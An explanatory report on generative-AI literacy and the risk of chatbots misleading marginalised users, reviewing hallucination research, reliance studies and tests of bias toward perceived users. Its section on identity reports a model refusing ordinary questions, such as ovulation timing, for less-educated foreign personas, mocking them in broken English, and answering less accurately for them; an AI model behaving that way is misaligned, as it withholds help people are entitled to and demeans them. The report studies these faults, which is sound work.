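# Low generative-AI literacy and the risk of being misled by chatbots in marginalised and under-resourced communities

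## What is generative-AI literacy, and who has less of it?

Generative-AI literacy is the ability to understand, use and critically evaluate computer systems that generate text or images. The most familiar are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which reply in ordinary language to almost any question a person types or speaks. People ask them for help with letters, homework, illnesses, taxes and legal trouble. Many replies are useful, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read as smoothly as the right ones. Whether people are misled therefore depends largely on whether they can judge a reply or know someone who can.

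The worry about poor and marginalised communities is that people with little background for judging a chatbot's answers, and no doctor, lawyer or adviser within reach, will act on false answers more often and suffer more when they do. Either claim could be true without the other.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on an enormous amount of text and learns statistical patterns from it. The model generates new text a small piece at a time, each one likely to follow what came before. Looking things up is a separate function that the chatbot may or may not use for a given question. According to OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, ChatGPT can retrieve and cite live web pages when its search tool is on. Without search, the reply comes only from what the model learned in training. The tool is on by default, but people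 have to look for the search icon or links to sources to tell whether an answer used it, and newcomers may not know that some answers use search and others do not.

Researchers use the word hallucination for a false or invented statement that an LLM presents as fact. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

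Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model has little to go on if the date appears once or never in its training text. The paper shows that a model's error rate when it generates text is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when it sorts valid statements from plausible errors. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in that text is true.

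Developers then refine the model, often to reduce such errors, and score it on benchmark tests. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that says when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why models keep guessing confidently.

OpenAI warns on its help page that even its latest models can give wrong answers in a confident tone, and that ChatGPT can make up quotations, studies and citations. Users therefore have little reason to trust an answer just because the chatbot didn't say "I don't know".

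Public discussion of LLMs in health seldom explains that they generate their answers. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 21,773 English-language items on the subject from December 2022 to December 2024 and used a language model to label which ones explained this. About 31% of the YouTube videos did. The share was under 3% for news articles, research press releases and Reddit posts, and 0.2% for TikTok videos. Someone could easily have followed this coverage for two years without learning that LLMs generate their answers, the fact that best explains their mistakes.

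### What the term covers

The idea of AI literacy is older than ChatGPT. Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, reviewed 150 documents and identified competencies that let people judge AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it as a tool in daily life and at work. One is knowing which problems AI handles well or badly, and so when to rely on human skills instead. Ng and colleagues (2021) proposed four dimensions of AI literacy: knowing and understanding AI, using and applying it, evaluating and creating it, and dealing with the ethical issues. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) adopts these dimensions.

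Both definitions date from before most people used general-purpose chatbots, and later writers have divided the idea further. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) distinguishes knowledge of AI, the habit of checking its claims, and the skill of adjusting how much one relies on it, because being well informed about AI is no guarantee of using its answers sensibly. No definition is settled, as Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, so two studies of "AI literacy" may well have measured different things.

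Generative-AI literacy overlaps with some older abilities and is easy to confuse with them. General literacy is the ability to read and write. Digital skill is the ability to use phones, computers and online services. Long and Magerko regard digital skill, but not programming, as a prerequisite for AI literacy. Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and act on health information. Domain knowledge is what a person already knows about the subject of the question. A retired nurse who has never heard of a language model may immediately spot a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer that a software engineer who can explain how the model works may miss.

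Domain knowledge does not always protect people from being misled, however. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that an LLM had made up. They add that skilled professionals are especially prone to such mistakes when they lack the time or resources to check.

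### Self-ratings and tests

Researchers measure AI literacy with self-reports or performance tests. In a self-report, people rate their own abilities, for instance by agreeing or disagreeing that they can recognise errors in an AI tool's output. A performance test, such as the 51-question one in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), has right and wrong answers. Most measures are self-reports. Verí reports that they made up 13 of the 16 AI-literacy scales a systematic review had found by mid-2024.

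The two kinds of score are only weakly related. Verí pooled three studies that measured both in the same people and found a correlation of .055, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This estimate is fragile because all three studies came from one research programme with German-speaking adults, and the study given 77% of the weight reported a correlation and a significance value that are inconsistent with each other. But Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, also found only weak correlations, between .07 and .24, among 288 teachers.

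Self-ratings are mainly evidence of confidence. They also seem a poor guide to behaviour, because students' self-ratings in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) did not predict how they handled an LLM's answers. Questionnaires about specific habits may be a better guide. People who scored higher on one that asks about verifying and reflecting judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task. But because most scales are general self-ratings, a published gap in AI literacy between two groups may partly or wholly reflect a difference in how able people feel.

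### Accepting and rejecting answers

Whether a chatbot helps or harms a person depends on what they do with each answer. The answer is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The answer is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

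*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured these outcomes and distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. People can distrust a system and still have to rely on it. For example, someone who doubts a chatbot may still use it for legal help if the nearest legal-aid office is two hours away.

Suppose a chatbot answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly. A person who accepts every answer gets 90 right answers and 10 errors, while a person who accepts none avoids the errors but loses the right answers. Neither is using judgement. Raees and Papangelis would not call even the first person's reliance appropriate, because appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. The second person may lose very little if they have other help, such as a family doctor, but may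 lose a lot if they don't. Researchers have paid less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people search for information with chatbots, warns that it can be just as harmful.

An LLM's answer does not always fit the grid. It can be partly correct, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, and questions such as whether to leave a job may have no agreed right answer.

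### Marginalised does not mean unskilled

A marginalised community has less access to services, power or representation, for example because of poverty, language, migration, disability or ethnicity. Under-resourced people lack money, connectivity, professional help or other sources they could use to check a chatbot's answer. The two often overlap, but a prosperous migrant who speaks little of the local language may be marginalised without being under-resourced, and a farmer from the country's majority group who lives in a remote district may be under-resourced without being marginalised.

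Disadvantaged groups do not necessarily have low AI literacy. Hossain studied 382 students at a public university in the United States where more than half of the undergraduates belong to minority groups and about a third are the first in their family to attend college. Many would call this student body disadvantaged, but Hossain classed 34.3% of the students as "strategic" users of LLMs for writing, who use them deliberately and evaluate the output, and only 4.5% as "dependent", or uncritical, users. The rest were split nearly evenly between two intermediate types.

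Within that student body, being a first-generation student significantly predicted heavier reliance on LLMs. Hossain interprets this as students using the chatbot in place of academic help that better-off students can get elsewhere. Students' beliefs about the value of AI predicted how much they relied on it, while their AI literacy predicted which of the four types they belonged to. The study covers one campus, with no richer university for comparison, and undergraduates are not the least educated members of any community. Still, the finding suggests that heavy use is not necessarily careless.

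### The second-order digital divide

Scholars of digital inequality once asked mainly who had an internet connection. They now distinguish a first-order divide, in who has access to a technology or takes it up, from a second-order divide, in how skilfully and for what purposes people use it. Some add a third, in who benefits. Chatbots make the second-order divide more important, because almost anyone with a connection can open one. In Italy, about 94% of households have internet access, so physical access can explain only a little of the difference between users.

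Savoldi and colleagues studied both divides there. Between May and August 2025 they surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults about their chatbot use, its purposes, their training and their self-rated literacy. Respondents volunteered after seeing the survey on social media, in messaging apps or in the press. As a result, 69% were graduates, against about 15% of the Italian population. The researchers reweighted the sample by age, gender and region and found little change, but they did not reweight by education, where the sample differs most from the population. They therefore consider their estimates of the divides conservative, which is plausible, though they could not test it.

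Four in five respondents had used a chatbot in the previous year. The odds of use (the chance of use divided by the chance of non-use) were 60% lower for women than for men, and people aged 65 or over had about a tenth of the odds of the youngest group. Graduates had 1.7 times the odds of non-graduates, and people on higher incomes had a similar advantage over those on lower incomes. The gender gap, after adjusting for experience with older tools such as machine translation, was 5 percentage points among under-35s and 17 among over-65s. Of the 373 non-users, 40% did not know that chatbots existed or did not know how to use them.

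Self-rated literacy among users followed a different pattern. Savoldi and colleagues asked users to rate their own knowledge and skill on six statements, scored from −2 to +2. Users under 35 averaged 0.36, and those aged 65 or over averaged −0.22. Women rated themselves somewhat lower than men after adjustment for the other characteristics. Neither education nor income made a detectable difference. Training did, but about half of the users had never had any, even though the sample included many graduates.

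The survey does not show that schooling stops mattering once a person has started using chatbots, because the scores are self-ratings and non-graduates who volunteer for an online questionnaire about language technology are probably not typical. Among untrained users, the difference between women's and men's self-ratings was too small to be statistically reliable. The gap was wider among trained users, because women's ratings rose less with training than men's. Either training does less for women, or trained women remain more modest about their skill. Savoldi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that women's lower ratings of their own digital ability do not always reflect a difference in performance.

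The second-order divide showed most clearly in what people used chatbots for. People with training used them more often for learning, writing and editing, and getting ideas. Training had no clear relation to how often people used them for leisure or to look up information. Savoldi and colleagues treat looking things up as a more passive and less rewarding use, though they call that ranking exploratory. The ranking looks doubtful for people without other help, for whom one correct answer about an eviction notice could be worth more than many polished emails.

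A chatbot's false answers do harm when people use it to look things up. Users aged 65 or over used chatbots this way more than the youngest users did, and they stood out for seeking medical advice. They were also the only age group that, on average, rated their own ability to recognise a chatbot's errors below the neutral point.

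## How does a wrong chatbot answer come to be believed?

Suppose a man with a bad headache and blurred vision asks a chatbot what to do, and it replies that he probably has eye strain and should rest and drink water. This advice could be dangerous, because a headache with disturbed vision is sometimes a sign of a stroke. But it harms him only if he misses the mistake, nobody else corrects him, and he follows the advice and stays at home.

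Harm from a chatbot's answer takes five steps: someone asks a question, the model errs, the user fails to notice, no other source corrects the answer, and the user acts on it. Preventing any one step prevents the harm. Low AI literacy, little domain knowledge and a lack of resources (time, mobile data, a professional to ask) all make harm more likely, but they matter at different steps. Knowing more about chatbots only partly makes up for having no doctor to phone.

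### Why small gaps multiply

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people use a chatbot, and each person asks one question. Group A gets wrong answers to 10% of its questions and accepts 30% of them. Group B gets wrong answers to 15% and accepts 50% of them.

| Invented figures | Wrong answers | Share of them accepted | People misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Group B | 150 | 50% | 75 |
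| B divided by A | 1.5 | 1.67 | 2.5 |

Group B ends up with 2.5 times as many misled people because two gaps multiply. Its members get wrong answers 1.5 times as often (the model-side gap) and are 1.67 times as likely to accept a wrong answer when they get one (the user-side gap). Fifty members of group B would still accept an error if they got answers as good as group A's, and 45 would if they judged answers as well as group A does. Counting only the misled does not show which gap to work on, and an experiment that shows everyone the same answers measures only the user-side gap.

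The later steps can widen the difference. If a relative, a nurse or a website corrects half of the errors that group A accepts but only a fifth of those that group B accepts, 15 people remain misled in group A and 60 in group B. The gap grows from 2.5-fold to fourfold, and that increase may have nothing to do with literacy. Group B may also ask more questions, because it has fewer other places to take them. If it asks twice as many, it accepts twice as many errors even if its judgement stays the same.

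### Asking the question

A doctor would ask a man with a headache whether it came on suddenly. A chatbot may ask too, but it often just answers what he typed. For *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with ten American public health professionals and ten members of the public who had looked for information on vaccines, opioid addiction or partner violence. The groups watched chatbots answer health questions and discussed the replies. The researchers concluded from these discussions that LLMs rely heavily on the user to start the conversation and supply the crucial details.

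Domain knowledge probably matters most when a person writes the question, because they have to know which details are crucial. In an Oxford health trial, for example, participants often left out relevant symptoms. AI literacy also helps, because someone who knows that a fuller question can produce a different answer has a reason to try again. Lack of resources can limit the benefit of both, since a person typing on a borrowed phone or paying for data by the megabyte will probably ask only one short question.

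A good general education does not guarantee that someone can judge a chatbot's answers. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) gave PowerPoint and Excel tasks to 16 people with little or no background in machine learning, ten of whom had a master's degree or a doctorate. Each person used both ordinary ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, and a version that drew on the software's documentation and suggested better wording for their questions. The the second version gave more accurate and relevant help, but participants did not perceive it as significantly better, and most struggled to see how their wording affected the replies. The study is small and GPT-4 is long out of date, but a better model would not by itself teach people how to question its answers.

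### How often models guess

An LLM that lacks a fact can admit it or guess, and current models differ widely in how often they guess. The AI testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. In November 2026, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

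It would be a mistake to conclude that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, the denominator is the questions that the model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its hallucination rate is 50% (20 of the 40 questions it did not answer correctly), but only 20% of all its responses are wrong.

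The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The figures marked "about" in the table are rough estimates, calculated from these two measures, of how often a user would receive a wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |
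| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% | 4% | about 2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, so its 59% corresponds to between an eighth and a fifth of all questions.

Opus gives more correct answers than Argon, but it also gives wrong answers about eight times as often. Which model is better for someone depends on the later steps of the chain. An expert who can spot wrong answers would probably prefer Opus. Someone who can't check the answers may be safer with Argon, which declines or only partly answers about half of the questions, as long as they can take those questions elsewhere.

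These questions are harder than most everyday ones. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 3,000 open-ended questions, which models answer without search or other tools. A chatbot that searches the web should do better. The models also ran at high or maximum effort, which people on free plans may not get, and the test suite is mainly in English.

Rates of this kind also go out of date quickly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported 81% for GPT-5. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so comparisons across that date are rough. OpenAI is evidently counting something different, since its announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% within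 hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026).

Benchmarks like this one catch false statements, but a reply can mislead without containing any. Zhou and colleagues list omissions, wrong priorities and exaggeration among the faults of LLM answers. A chatbot may give someone with a violent partner the sensible-sounding advice to set clear boundaries, but one professional in the focus groups warned that announcing boundaries to an abuser can trigger further abuse. The experts on partner violence also said that a safety plan always comes first and that leaving it out is harmful. Participants also noticed that the numbered or bulleted lists chatbots often use look like rankings even when the order means nothing.

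Users have less influence over this step than over the others. Those who understand chatbots can still turn on search or choose a model that guesses less, and those with money can pay for a better one. Whether chatbots also give worse answers to some groups than to others is a separate question.

### Failing to notice

The usual ways of judging a speaker work badly on a chatbot, because sounding fluent and friendly doesn't indicate whether it is right. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a chatty manner makes people believe false health claims. McVerry (2026) describes their experiment in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, where Sundar works.

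Liao and Sundar told 477 people online that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared list, and the assistant gave a false answer in either a highly conversational or a plainer style. One false answer was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants then rated the chatbot's credibility. Those who got the conversational version were more likely to find the information credible, even when it was blatantly wrong.

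The researchers explain this using what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's tendency to assume that machines lack human intuition and judgement. A conversational reply weakens that assumption. Sundar adds that the reply seems tailored to the person's question. This explanation suggests that AI literacy should help, since someone who knows how an LLM generates text has a reason to ignore its conversational style. But the experiment compared styles, so it doesn't show whether more literate users are better at resisting them.

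Liao and Sundar also varied how participants could check an answer. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button that checked the answer before they could go on. A third group could choose whether to click such a button, and the rest had no way to check. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half did so when it was optional.

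The required check is better evidence that checking works than the optional one, because people who chose to click may already have been more doubtful. Every answer in the experiment was false, so a general rise in suspicion would look the same as better judgement. Separating the two would require including correct answers and seeing whether people still trusted them.

For *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 adults, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, to read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about five health problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. The researchers judged ten of the chatbot's replies accurate and five inaccurate, without a clinician's review. Eight replies had a confident tone and seven a tentative one, and seven carried a disclaimer. For each reply, participants rated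 on a seven-point scale whether it was accurate, whether it sounded confident, whether they would follow it and whether they would seek a second opinion.

People trusted the inaccurate advice about two points less than the accurate advice, a large difference on such a scale. Still, between 11% and 36% of participants, depending on the reply, judged the wrong advice accurate. The highest figure was for the reply that opened this chain, in which the chatbot attributed a headache with disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration. The lowest was for a reply that said heartburn is never dangerous. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that false reassurance is easier to detect for conditions that everyone knows to be serious. Their figures do not fit this explanation well, since 27% believed the wrong advice on chest pain, more than believed the wrong advice on a rash or heartburn.

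On average, participants rated the tentative replies about as confident (5.0) as the confident ones (4.9). Their ratings varied more with accuracy, averaging 5.4 for accurate replies and 4.0 for inaccurate ones. This may partly be because advice sounded more confident to people who already agreed with it. The two tones may also have hardly differed, since a chatbot wrote the replies and the researchers did not check that the tone came across.

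This does not contradict Liao and Sundar, who varied how conversational the chatbot was, which is different from how certain it sounds. Their design is also better for judging style, because Denecke and Gabarron showed everyone the same replies in the same order, without systematically crossing accuracy, tone and disclaimers. Denecke and Gabarron therefore present their results as associations rather than effects.

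Disclaimers had no consistent link with caution either. Depending on the scenario, between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion after a reply with a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 89% after a reply without one. The survey cannot isolate the effect of a disclaimer, because the wording varied and three of the replies without one were wrong answers that left most people wanting a second opinion. But its results and the failure of the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment give some reason to doubt that a generic warning protects anyone.

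### Does low literacy mean credulity?

Denecke and Gabarron asked participants how confident they were in understanding health information. Those with low ratings trusted the chatbot only slightly more, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). This is weak evidence for the idea that people who understand less are more trusting. Age and earlier use of chatbots for medical advice had no significant link with trust either.

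The survey is weak evidence that literacy does not matter. Only six of the 115 participants rated themselves on the unconfident side of the scale, and all of them came from an online panel, so the survey included very few of the people this report is about. Participants also rated themselves on only one question, which was about health, not AI. Denecke and Gabarron did not ask about education.

Even with a better sample, the analysis could not have shown whether people with low health literacy are worse at telling which answers to trust, which the user-side gap in the invented example depends on. It related literacy to a person's trust across all 15 replies, right and wrong together. A participant who rates the ten accurate replies 5 and the five inaccurate ones 3 has the same average trust as one who rates every reply about 4.3, but only the first can tell good advice from bad. The survey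 therefore counts only against the idea that people with low health literacy trust chatbots much more overall.

If low AI literacy makes it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones, warnings may just lead people to reject both. Knowledge of the subject or an easy way to check answers would help them more. Warnings would be the natural remedy if the problem were that people believe chatbots too readily.

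In Khurana and colleagues' study of software help, most participants often followed the chatbot's instructions word for word, even when the instructions were wrong, without noticing the errors. The researchers attribute this partly to participants' lack of expertise in the software and partly to a misunderstanding of how an LLM works, which led them to trust it too much.

Noticing errors also affects later trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 adults, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds of the LLM users among them had met a hallucination, and most of these had recognised it by the poor quality of the content. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% of users reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had never heard of hallucinations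 until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that every answer an AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure.

People can learn this way only from errors they notice. Those who know little about a subject miss more errors, so the chatbot will seem more reliable to them than it is, and they have less reason to become careful.

### When nothing else corrects the answer

A user who accepts a wrong answer can still learn the truth from a doctor, a neighbour or a second website. Resources probably matter more than literacy at this step. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, checking took one click, and over half of those who had the choice did not check. Outside the laboratory, checking may mean reading three web pages in a second language, using up a data allowance or losing a day's wages to visit a clinic.

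Checking is uncommon even where it is fairly easy. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users checked regularly. Some people use the chatbot instead of a source that might have corrected it. Nineteen of Ryser and colleagues' participants said LLMs were replacing search engines for them.

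AI literacy helps with one easy check, which is asking the same question again in a new conversation. This would have shown that the model that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai was guessing. Agreement between the replies is much weaker evidence, since a model can repeat the same mistake. A citation is not proof either. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted answers more when they came with references, even invented ones, but lost that trust when they looked the references up. To check a reference, a person needs to know that chatbots make them up, and needs the time, data and reading skill to open and read it.

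### Acting on the answer

Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about, though they relied on it heavily for everyday matters. That rule is sensible, but recognising that a question is important takes some domain knowledge. The man with the headache may think his question is an everyday matter, and the chatbot's reply encourages him to think so.

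AI literacy can still help at this point by prompting people to delay steps they cannot undo. How much harm an error does depends on a person's resources. If two people lose a month's payment after acting on the same wrong advice about a benefits claim, the one with savings can get by while the other falls behind on the rent.

Denecke and Gabarron's participants were less willing to follow the wrong advice than the right advice, with average ratings of 2.4 to 3.8 against 4.3 to 5.9. These ratings reflect what people said they would do in imagined situations. After reading the eye-strain reply, 74% said they would seek a second opinion. Most of them lived in countries where seeing a doctor is usually possible. Someone a day's journey from the nearest clinic might have the same doubts about the reply and still stay at home.

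## Do chatbots give worse answers to marginalised users?

Some people may receive more wrong answers than others, regardless of how well they judge those answers. A chatbot could respond differently based on who the user seems to be, for example someone with little schooling or from another country. It could also perform worse in some languages than in others. The evidence is considerably stronger for the effect of language than for that of perceived identity.

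### Telling the model who is asking

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) ran the best-known test of whether a user's identity affects a chatbot's answers, in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question and compared the answers with those the same models gave without a biography. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B.

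One biography is of Jimmy, who is from a small town in Texas, had little schooling, and likes fishing and fixing old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village, has the same hobbies and writes in broken English. The educated characters include a Harvard neuroscientist and an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect.

On TruthfulQA, all three models gave significantly fewer correct answers to the less educated characters and to the non-native speakers than when given no biography. On SciQ the drop was clear for Claude, weaker for Llama and too small to be reliable for GPT-4. Accuracy fell most for less educated non-native speakers.

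Jimmy and Alexei differ in more than one way, so the researchers also wrote biographies that varied only in education and country, with identical hobbies and very similar wording. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
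| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4's results hardly changed. Llama did badly with every biography, including the educated American's, so its poor results look more like a small model's sensitivity to irrelevant text than discrimination. Claude lost 26 points for the less educated Iranian and at most four for anyone else. The study's most alarming result is therefore largely about Claude.

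Refusals count as failures in these figures, so part of Claude's drop comes from questions it refused to answer. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.61% of questions that came without a user biography. The rate stayed close to this baseline for users with only one of the two traits, at 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama refused fewer than 2% of questions from every group.

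The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% of those to educated users. One reply gave the right answer, a bar graph, in mock broken English. Claude also declined to tell a villager on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, and suggested talking about fishing or old cars instead, though it answered the question correctly for the other characters. A refusal does not give anyone a false belief, but it does the most harm to people who have nobody else to ask.

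Poole-Dayan and colleagues propose two causes for the lower accuracy. First, the training text may contain the prejudices about non-native speakers that psychologists have documented in people. Second, people who rate answers during training probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe when they know little about a topic, so a model may learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. Kabbara, quoted in MIT News, thinks the refusals may come from training that encourages a model to withhold information from people it might misinform. The study did not test any of these explanations.

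The researchers acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. They tested only English questions, and a multiple-choice quiz is very different from a request for advice. They argue that the set-up is less artificial than it looks because features such as ChatGPT's memory carry details from one conversation to the next. That is a fair point, but a stored detail that someone is a cleaner with two children is not much like a paragraph of broken English about village life.

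### Newer models

Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026, when all three models were already out of date. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test, using the original biographies, on the leading models of late 2026.

Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closest to a replication in *Who's Asking?*. They put one-line descriptions of the user before factual questions and told the models to be objective. Descriptions that implied a basic reading level cut Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on biomedical questions from 40% to 31%. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 53% to 51% on those questions, though it fell from 55% to 49% on a harder science test. Some of the basic-reading-level descriptions were of young students, so the models may have been simplifying their answers for children.

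Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 32% of a set of obscure factual questions right with no description of a person, 15% with a description of a credulous person and 16% with a description of a sceptical one. The drop therefore doesn't seem specific to the people who are easiest to mislead.

Akpinar and colleagues also read 2,000 cases in which a description changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something that it had answered without the description. One model told an orthodontist that it could not answer a question about a European river because its knowledge was of dentistry. Orthodontists are not usually marginalised, and much of the loss in accuracy seems to come from a mismatch between the person and the question. Descriptions that suited the question sometimes raised accuracy.

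A mismatch between the user and the question might also explain some of the earlier results, since it is odd for a fisherman to ask about thermal energy in bombs. But it can't easily explain why Claude 3 Opus did so much worse for the less educated Iranian than for the less educated American with the same hobbies.

More recent models still lose some accuracy when given irrelevant personal details. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measured drops of up to 4.3% on standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. OpenAI's models were fairly robust and Google's Gemini models less so. These losses are far smaller than Claude 3 Opus's 26 points, and the tests did not focus on marginalised users.

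### What real conversations reveal

Most people never tell a chatbot their level of education or their race, but a model may infer them from clues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of clue about race: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit statement. It used 14.8 million prompts asking GPT-5.2 and two smaller models for advice on health, law and salaries. The kind of clue affected the answers more than the race it pointed to. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some clues produced more favourable answers for Black users and others less favourable ones.

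A serious problem with biography studies is that a bias that appears when people state who they are may vanish or reverse when they don't. For example, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small models refused more often when users said they were Black, but hardly ever when the request was in African American dialect.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. They added a question about benefits, medical care, law, politics or pay to thousands of real conversations between volunteers and chatbots, then compared the replies across groups. Even between the most different groups, the models answered at most 2.5 questions in 50 differently. Education made less difference than almost any other trait.

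The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to guess the volunteers' characteristics from their conversations. Its guesses about education were no better than random, so the model would have had little basis for treating less educated people differently. It did better than simple guessing on English proficiency.

The study by Neplenbroek and colleagues is the best evidence against a large identity effect, but it measured whether advice differed between groups, not whether it was right. The three models that gave the advice were small or medium-sized, and each was given one earlier conversation, whereas a chatbot with a memory may have hundreds. Individual conversations also changed the recommended salary by up to $20,000. The subject of the earlier conversation predicted the advice better than any trait of the person, and people from different groups tend to talk about different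 things.

### Writing in imperfect or non-standard English

A chatbot can give some people worse answers without inferring anything about them, because its answers depend on how they word their prompts. In *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native English speakers. On questions with an objective answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers, and the other four models showed gaps of a point or less. On the one subjective task, predicting a reviewer's rating of food, the models did better for non-native speakers. The gaps on objective questions widened when the researchers told the models whether the writer was a native speaker.

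The one-point gap is reassuring, but all the participants had at least the English of a high-school or university graduate. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) covered a wider range in *Lost in Translation* by having a model translate real Chinese prompts into English of varying quality. They gave 5,000 English prompts to 34 open models and had another model score the replies on a five-point scale. Each aspect of the prompt was rated on a four-point scale, and a one-point improvement in an aspect went with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Moving from very poor to excellent on one aspect would therefore add roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points. For comparison, using a model ten times the size added about 0.2.

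The replies did not reproduce spelling mistakes, but they reflected weak organisation and limited vocabulary in the prompts. That matters to someone with poor English who uses a chatbot to write a job application. But the study is about writing tasks and offers little evidence on whether imperfect English produces more false statements. One of the aspects it examined is how fully the prompt develops its ideas, which depends as much on what people say as on how well they say it.

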